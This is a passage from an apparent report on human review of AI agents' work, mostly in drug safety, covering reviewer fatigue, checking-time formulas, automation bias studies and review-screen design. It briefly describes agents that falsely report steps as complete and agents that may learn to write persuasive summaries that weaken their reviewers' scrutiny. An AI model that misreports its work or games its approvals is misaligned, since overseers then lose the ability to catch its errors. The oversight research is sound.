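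Under the formula, reviewing the riskiest cases first would remove this harm, because extra low-risk cases would come last and could not affect the earlier reviews. A drug company can sort a day's reports this way if it also watches the deadlines, but this isn't possible for someone who approves an agent's actions as they happen. The formula also assumes a single reviewer who takes no breaks, but a company could add reviewers instead of escalating fewer cases.

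Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and the finding that full escalation is less safe depends on that assumption. The percentages also depend on Turan's own labels. To test how debatable such labels are, Turan had a language model play a cautious labeller, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The pragmatic labeller called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. No people took part in either exercise, and Turan presents the result as a reason to study real reviewers.

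### Whether real reviewers tire

The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

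The decline is steep, but even fresh reviewers did far worse than the perfect reviewer in Turan's simulation. If a fresh reviewer misses five dangerous commands in six, limiting her workload solves only a small part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic does not state whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and it published the study to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

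Scrutiny may also fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period. The study did not measure code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified by improvements in the agents' code.

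The strongest evidence that fatigue does not always matter comes from breast cancer screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. As the experts examined 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, their cancer detection did not fall. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55.

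These experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. In the Norwegian study *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, which covered about 3 million readings, the estimated share of cancers detected fell only from 88.7% at the tenth position in a batch to 87.7% at the sixtieth. In a workshop study of 197 radiologists, false alarms became more common during the morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites that study as evidence of fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that experiments are a poor guide to clinical practice because participants know that no real patient is at risk.

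Other work suggests that the kind of interruption matters more than total workload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 clinicians responded to computer reminders about patient care. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The number of visits they handled had no detectable effect, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These rates do not measure errors, because dismissing a reminder can be the right decision.

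*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, a study of food-safety inspections, found that inspectors cited fewer violations after they had spent more time inspecting that day, and when an inspection was likely to make them finish late. They cited more after visiting a business with poor compliance. Inspectors might therefore do better if they saw problems more often, but people checking an agent that rarely makes mistakes would see few.

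No single fatigue curve fits all these results. The steepest decline occurred when permission requests, almost all of them harmless, interrupted people who were trying to do something else. Experts whose whole task was to examine images at their own pace declined little. A physician who sets aside two hours to read safety reports may be more like these experts, but none of the studies tested this. Before a company sends fewer cases to people because of fatigue, it should measure whether its own reviewers get worse during a session. Removing repeated and uninformative escalations is a safer first step.

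Mou and colleagues propose a method that assumes no particular curve and instead uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions to decide whether to send her the next case. They tested it on simulated reviewers, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real people who had labelled images. The method needs fairly prompt feedback on whether the reviewer was right, which is difficult in practice because a drug company may not find out for months, if ever.

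### How long to check each case

Once a case reaches a reviewer, she has to decide when to stop checking it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this decision as a search for an error in a draft, using classical search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. Her chance of having found it after V minutes is

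s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, she finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each further minute finds less than the one before. An error that she finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later, often someone else's. The expected cost of checking and its consequences is

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Another minute of checking adds one minute to the cost. On average it saves q × (c − R) ÷ κ × e^(−V/κ) minutes, which is the chance of finding an error in that minute times the saving from finding it. Checking is worth starting only if the first minute saves more than it costs. This is true when q is above

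q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

The saving shrinks as she goes on, and she should stop when it falls to one minute per minute. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if nobody catches it. Then q† is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
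| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The last column shows that, as long as checking is worthwhile, the same share of drafts goes out with an error however good the agent is, because the reviewer responds to each improvement by spending less time checking. A low catch rate is therefore not always a sign of careless work. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who finds 58% of the errors is checking as thoroughly as these costs justify. If the company finds 8.5 escaped errors per 1,000 drafts unacceptable, it has set c too low.

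Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and the number of errors that escape. If linking each statement to its source halves κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many errors escape. A higher c also reduces escaped errors, but it lengthens the check. If c is 6,000 minutes per escaped error, the reviewer should spend about 24 minutes on the same draft without the links, and fewer than one draft in 1,000 would go out with an error.

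The value of κ also depends on the kind of error. A reviewer comparing a draft with its source document may find a wrong age in a minute, but may need an hour of rereading to notice that the draft doesn't mention paracetamol. With κ = 60 and the original costs, checking for omissions is worthwhile only if more than 10% of drafts contain one. If c = 6,000, that threshold falls to 1%. A company that uses one average κ for all errors could therefore give its reviewers enough time to find the easy errors but almost no time for the most important ones.

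The same reasoning helps when time is short. Suppose a reviewer has 20 drafts with a 10% chance of an error and 20 with a 2% chance. The best review times add up to 333 minutes, but she has only 200. The best way to make up the difference is to cut the same number of minutes, about 3.3, from every review, which leaves 9 minutes for each of the riskier drafts and 1 minute for each of the others. Cutting every review by 40% would take too much time from the riskier drafts.

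Lijo's model makes strong simplifying assumptions: a draft has at most one important error, repairs always succeed, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The exact formula also depends on the assumed search curve. The hardest value to supply is c, since nobody knows how many minutes a missed liver warning is worth. Lijo leaves the choice of c to the user, so a company should try several values before relying on the result.

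### A reviewer who trusts the agent too much

A reviewer decides how long to check a draft based on how often she thinks the agent is wrong. If 10% of drafts contain an error but she believes only 1% do, she checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes. About 85 drafts per 1,000 then still contain an error after her review, instead of 8.5.

She saves about 12 minutes per draft, including the time she no longer spends on repairs. But the extra errors that escape lose the company 46 minutes, for a net loss of about 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo's general formula for the net loss is κ × (m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which she underestimates the error rate. The formula applies as long as both the true error rate and the rate she believes are above q†.

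Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are wastes about 7 minutes per draft. If the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore better to check too much than too little. A company that times its reviewers without counting the errors they miss will conclude the opposite, because overconfident reviewers look faster.

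Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of them. It could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups would therefore save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

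When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase in checking. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it looked up everything in every review. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

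In the test of over-trust, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the correct rate. The false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes through the errors that the reviewer missed.

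Warning the reviewer to treat the agent's claimed record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the record as unverified and then checked nothing. A company that uses one AI system to check another should therefore leave reassuring error rates out of the instructions unless it has measured them.

The experiment used one model, planted errors and a task where every figure had an exact source. The instructions stated the costs, and 3% is below the break-even point, so the reviewer was largely doing the arithmetic it had been given. The results do not show how people behave, because a person may tire, worry about blame or want to go home. Answering that question requires separate studies of over-reliance in people.

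### When checking can stop

According to the formula, checking is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below q†. A company can't observe that rate directly and has to infer it from drafts that somebody has checked thoroughly. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of 352 error-free drafts in a row would be 5%, so after 352 consecutive clean audits the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.85%. Dividing 3 by q† gives roughly the number of consecutive clean audits needed for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than q†.

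Even a good agent would often fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is below the limit, would get through 352 drafts without an error only 17% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would pass 70% of the time. If the company loses 6,000 minutes to an escaped error instead of 600, it needs almost 3,600 clean audits.

Fewer clean audits are needed when errors do less damage. In Lijo's experiment, the break-even rate of 4.5% required about 67. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error of its own, so at those stakes the company could have skipped the review.

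The audits have to cover the same kind of work that will go unchecked. For example, 352 clean reports of mild rashes would not justify releasing liver failure reports unchecked. The drafts also need to be reasonably independent, because 352 versions of ten cases contain much less information than 352 separate cases. If the company changes the model or procedure, the count should start again, because the old audits were of a different system. An auditor who misses errors would make the record look better than it is, so measuring the real error rate needs a more careful test than counting the errors that ordinary reviewers report.

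### When the law requires a review

Both calculations assume that a company can decide how much human review is worth the cost. The law may require review regardless, as the EU's anti-money-laundering rules will when a bank accepts or refuses a customer. If the bank's agent made errors in only 0.1% of files, Lijo's formula, with the costs above, would put the optimal amount of checking at zero. The bank would still need a person to intervene, even after thousands of clean audits. It also could not escalate only 64% of these decisions to allow for its compliance officers' fatigue.

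One reason for such rules is that the company chooses which costs to enter in the formula. Its figures may leave out the harm to an honest importer who cannot open an account, or to a patient who never receives a warning about liver damage. Human intervention can also serve purposes other than catching errors. A customer who wants to challenge a refusal needs somebody who can explain it and has the authority to change it, even if the agent was right.

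A company should therefore identify the reviews that the law requires before it calculates anything. For those cases, it can reduce fatigue by adding reviewers, shortening sessions and reordering the queue, but it cannot review fewer of them. It can use the formula for checking time to justify a review longer than the legal minimum, but not a shorter one, such as a 50-second look at a file whose ownership chart takes ten minutes to read.

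The company's own procedure can create a similar obligation. If the approved SOP requires a physician to review every report, skipping the review is a deviation, whatever the error rate, until the company changes the SOP. Where neither the law nor the SOP requires a review, which may be true of coding routine reports, the calculation can support a decision to review less. The risk assessment that CIOMS expects can then include the measured error rate, the assumed cost of an undetected error, and the results if that cost were ten times higher.

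## What reviewers find and what they miss

Real reviewers often look straight at a mistake and accept it, whereas in Lijo's model a reviewer who keeps looking eventually finds the error. In the experiments below, people caught between a fifth and four-fifths of the errors. The rate depended heavily on the kind of error and on whether the reviewer could have handled the case correctly alone.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

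The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three small studies of how well people notice mistakes made by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The agent displays its plan, a running description of its actions and a series of screenshots, and it asks for approval before an action that is hard to undo. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

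In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The first task was to put the right pizza order in an online cart, and the person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts. The second was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. The researchers counted 5 of 10 attempts as wrong, and only one of the other five was fully correct. The third was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong.

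The mistakes were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and the agent had asked the other about it. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two.

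Participants also did not always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the result anyway.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays by hand. Participants judged whether the agent's answer to each finished task was correct, and they could always open its full trace.

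| Display | What it contains | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what a correct answer requires, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

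Participants caught the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart. But the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 15 and 9 judgements out of 23, and each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants also spent the longest on the specification and opened the full trace more often when they used it, so part of its advantage may be that it made people check more.

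The third study tested a display that combined the best features. The display linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display.

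Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although with so few people this could be chance. When they missed an error, they were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. A company that chose its review screen by measuring reviewers' speed or confidence would pick the new display, but its reviewers would miss just as many errors.

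### Why a reasonable process reassures people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A sensible sequence of steps is evidence that the agent did not skip or misorder anything important, but poor evidence that it carried out each step correctly. The right way to solve the aquarium task is to look up the daily and annual prices, multiply and subtract, and a flowchart of those steps looks the same if the agent guessed one of the prices. Similarly, a flowchart for the adverse reaction report that the agent dated 24 March would show a duplicate search, medical coding and a due date in the order the procedure prescribes, but not that the search covered only accepted reports and so missed the daughter's phone call.

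People also tend to check what is easy to check. Participants redid the arithmetic and compared the screenshots with the text, then missed an error elsewhere. Each successful check made the answer seem more reliable, even though the check had no bearing on the faulty part. One participant said they could verify particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

The checklist had a related flaw. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as complete received a green tick. For many steps, a company can avoid this by having software set the ticks from the tool records, so that a tick beside "searched for duplicates" means the search ran. The list of assumptions is harder to automate, because the model has to identify its own assumptions. Two participants reasonably suspected that a short list meant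 missing entries.

These studies involved 28 different people in all, working on everyday web tasks, and the last study set a soft limit of five minutes per answer. A drug safety physician knows her subject far better than these participants knew aquarium prices. But at least half the answers in the second and third studies were wrong, which gave the participants more reason to be suspicious than a physician who meets one error in a hundred reports.

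### Wrong advice given to clinicians

Larger experiments have given professionals, mostly clinicians, advice from an AI system. These experiments mainly measure how often people follow wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about whether a physician would notice that a narrative leaves out the paracetamol.

In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, conducted in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

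Physicians given flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the harm in the other three was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger still.

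The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. But the trained physicians were still susceptible to automation bias, so training reviewers may not be enough for companies that plan to deal with it that way.

Two other studies show in more detail what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical documents before it answers, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the randomised crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. With the model, 477 diagnoses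 changed from wrong to right and 32 got worse.

The table covers the cases behind those averages. Some of its figures follow from the published counts by subtraction.

| | Dermatology questions | Lung tissue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements made with AI | 736 | 5,264 |
| AI was wrong | 92 | 120 |
| Person ended up right despite the AI's error | 31 (34%) | 26 (22%) |
| Person gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one | 17 | 12 |
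| Person was wrong without AI, among all cases | 29% | 17% |
| Person was wrong without AI, among cases where the AI was wrong | 48% | At least 67% |

The AI improved average accuracy in both studies, but people corrected only a third or less of its errors. In most of the uncorrected cases, the expert had started with a wrong answer, and the AI's agreement left it in place. In the 44 cases where a dermatology physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never reached the right answer.

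This affects estimates of how many errors will get past review. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, is wrong in 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. But if the reviewer, like the pathologists, would also be wrong in two-thirds of the cases the agent gets wrong, both are wrong in about 3.3%. A company that assumed independence would expect 5 missed errors per 1,000 cases and get about 33, even if the agent's answers did not influence the reviewer.

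Experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice from an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice moved them from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Correct advice moved them in the other direction 29 times, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

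Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training also gave marked protection.

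### Which errors people notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how catch rates depend on the kind of error. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and asked each to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants had the original table and the rules for reading it on the same screen. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were.

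| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelt or invented value, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Real value from the table, but for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Value that does not count under the rules | 31% |

The first two are wrong facts, which a reviewer can find by comparing the output with its source. The third is closer to a wrong assumption, and most participants missed it although they had the rules in front of them. Leniency alone does not explain the results, because only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure in one table that took a good grasp of the rules to recognise as correct. A reviewer can likewise catch the wrong due date of 24 March only by knowing the rule.

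The experiment also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed (68% compared with 66%). The extra work apparently made people more willing to accept suggestions, but no worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. A draft-and-queue screen creates the same pressure to accept. One way to reduce it is to let reviewers report an error without having to correct it.

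Two results ran against common expectations. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, although it was only £0.75. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no more alert afterwards than people who saw three correct ones. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. That finding is a correlation, and more than half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey.

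Most participants were unfamiliar with emissions accounting and earned about £2 for the task, so trained reviewers should do better than 31%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also describes this experiment, concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025.

### Experts who do their own work

Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found it with four that did not, and looked for differences in their participants and tasks.

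Five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work. For example, medical students had to label articles by topic. Three more tested experts on tasks that matched their own jobs, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found none also tested experts on realistic tasks. (The groups add up to ten instead of nine because the lists of studies in the survey do not quite match.)

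Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier experiments came from participants with no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. This is plausible, and a good reason not to apply the 31% from the emissions experiment to a compliance officer. But the studies also differed in other ways. Several of those that found the bias asked people to predict an uncertain outcome, which may make anyone rely more on advice.

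The newer clinical results support half of this explanation. The pathologists in the lung trial were doing something close to their normal work, and the AI's wrong predictions led them to abandon a correct diagnosis only 12 times in 5,264. They still corrected only 22% of the AI's errors, because most of those errors were in cases they also found difficult. Expertise seems to help reviewers keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong more than it helps them catch errors in cases that both they and the AI find difficult. A company should therefore use reviewers who know the job, but it should not assume they will catch most errors.

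The survey also notes that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted when searching through text or images. This matters for drug safety because a physician who reads only the highlighted parts of a hospital doctor's email could approve an accurate narrative without reading the sentence about the patient's other medicines.

### Loss of skill and attention

The experiments so far measure reviewers on a single day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers get worse the longer they do the job.

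They argue that a reviewer needs to know the work, understand what the agent is doing, and be in the habit of questioning it. People maintain these abilities by doing the work. Once an agent does it, they practise less and mostly watch, and their attention drifts because the agent usually needs no correction. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, when she wrote that operators become less prepared to handle a system's rare failures as the system becomes more capable.

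Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. If developers train the agent on approvals as a sign of good work, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which further weaken scrutiny.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. It also measured how doctors performed without the AI, whereas a reviewer at a checkpoint still has the agent's output.

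Other evidence is less direct. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris described the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who move from doing a task to monitoring it lose track of the situation. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) found that experienced programmers assume that a coding agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People misled by the flowchart took the same shortcut. A widely reported experiment measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it has little to do with checking someone else's work.

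None of these studies followed the reviewers of an agent's reports for months and measured how many errors they caught. The closest is a study by Yu, Jia and colleagues, in which code reviewers became readier to approve AI-written code as they gained experience, but it did not measure whether the extra approvals were mistakes. The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with support from neighbouring fields. It justifies inexpensive precautions, and a company could test it on its own staff.

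One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user is expected to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations depend on users' attention, which is declining. The last Magentic-UI study supports this argument, since participants with a much better display did not find more errors.

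Oversight may become harder as agents improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an economic model in which the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers engaged. This result is theoretical and does not come from observing real reviewers. Choosing a less reliable system would also be odd for a drug company, which would be accepting more errors in the hope that reviewers catch them.

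### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that this reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche also conclude that people use AI more appropriately when they have already formed a view.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is only a partial remedy. Everyone in the dermatology and tumour cell experiments judged first, and the dermatology physicians still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so they do not measure how much judging first helped. Judging first also can't correct an error that the reviewer and the agent share.

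A company that records reviewers' first judgements can also count how often the agent's answer changes a reviewer's mind for better or worse. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) counted these changes among people who classified medical images. After seeing the AI's answer, they changed 184 wrong decisions to right and 59 right ones to wrong, as judged by the data set's original labels, a gain of 4.9 points. The gain was only 1.5 points, with 61 changes for the better and 40 for the worse, when the decisions on the 27 unambiguous images were judged by an independent standard set by radiologists. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the sets of images differ. Still, a company that counts such changes needs a reference that does not come from the agent or its training data.

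The method suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether a reaction is serious or whether two reports concern the same patient. For a narrative, a physician could read the source documents, list the facts the report must contain, and only then open the draft. If her list includes the paracetamol, she will notice that the draft omits it. These experiments did not test that version, but it is one of the few remedies aimed at omissions. Making the list takes extra time, and Mitchell and colleagues point to early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A company would therefore probably reserve this approach for its riskiest steps.

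### Source links and warnings

Links from each statement to its source are useful on average. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether the sources CORA cited supported its answer. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, and 66% of the time when they did not.

That reliability makes the exceptions dangerous. The table covers only cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

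| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a source appeared to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their correct answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already agreed with CORA by then. But participants in the Magentic-UI studies also justified their mistakes by citing the mere presence of evidence.

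A drug safety report could mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent classifies the mother's liver failure as expected and links to the product label, which lists raised liver enzymes. The link works, the passage is real, and it concerns the liver. A reviewer has to notice that liver failure is much more severe than raised enzymes. The screen could prompt her to check whether the passage states the claim or only deals with the same subject.

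*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and otherwise can increase it. This helps explain why links work better for some checks than others. A reviewer can confirm the patient's age in seconds from a link to her date of birth, but a link to a paper on liver damage does not show whether the tablets caused hers. Image-based explanations also gave no significant protection in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, in which systematically biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points.

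Links from the draft to its sources also cannot show what the draft leaves out. A screen could highlight every passage in the source documents that the draft does not use, which would make the daughter's remark about paracetamol stand out. This is untested, and with long medical records the screen might highlight so much that nobody would read the highlighted passages.

Warnings about particular cases have better experimental support. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the system's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three language models of different families, with a red, amber or green light.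 These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it does not show which of them helped. The lights also depend on the other models recognising the error. If all three overlook the paracetamol, the reviewer will see a green light beside an incomplete narrative and may read it less carefully than she would with no light.

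### Rotation and regular unaided work

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts, and rotation between different tasks or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. The evidence for rotation comes mostly from research on attention, not from trials with people who review AI output. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), one of the studies they cite, favours a real break over a change of task, so a company that moves a tired reviewer from narratives to duplicate matches may gain less than it expects. A reviewer who changes tasks every week also has less chance to notice that the agent keeps making the same mistake.

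Regular unaided work addresses the loss of skill more directly. If physicians get worse at writing and assessing cases because they no longer do it, they should keep doing some of that work themselves. The colonoscopy study makes this advice plausible, but it did not test whether practice prevents the decline or how much practice is enough.

The extra time is at least easy to estimate. In the early time study at Wörwag Pharma, processing a case took about 90 minutes by hand and 15 with AI. If staff did one case in 20 by hand, the average would rise from 15 minutes to just under 19, and most of the saving would remain. The company should choose those cases at random and include some difficult ones, because a physician who practises only on mild rashes will not stay good at judging liver failure.

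The agent can process the same cases separately, and no one sees its drafts until the physician has finished. Comparing the two versions will then reveal facts that either of them left out, including some that a reviewer who started from the agent's draft would probably never have noticed were missing.

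## Testing the checkpoint and watching it in use

Having a physician process some cases without the agent can reveal errors that ordinary review misses, but it does not measure how many of the agent's errors a company's reviewers catch. To measure that, the company has to give reviewers cases whose errors it already knows and keep auditing a sample of the work they approve.

### Catch rate, false rejections and escaped errors

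The reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors reaching the checkpoint that she detects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct cases that she rejects. The escaped-error rate is the share of released cases that still contain an error.

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows little by itself. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain an error.

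| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 75 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct reports rejected | 9 of 900 (1%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
| Approval rate | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Approved reports that contain an error | 25 (2.7%) | 70 (7.6%) |

A change in the approval rate, such as code reviewers approving more AI-written code over time, is just as ambiguous, and so are counts of how often people interrupt an agent. By contrast, the share of Claude Code testers who refused a planted dangerous command, 13.6%, is a catch rate for one kind of error.

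### Planting errors in ordinary cases

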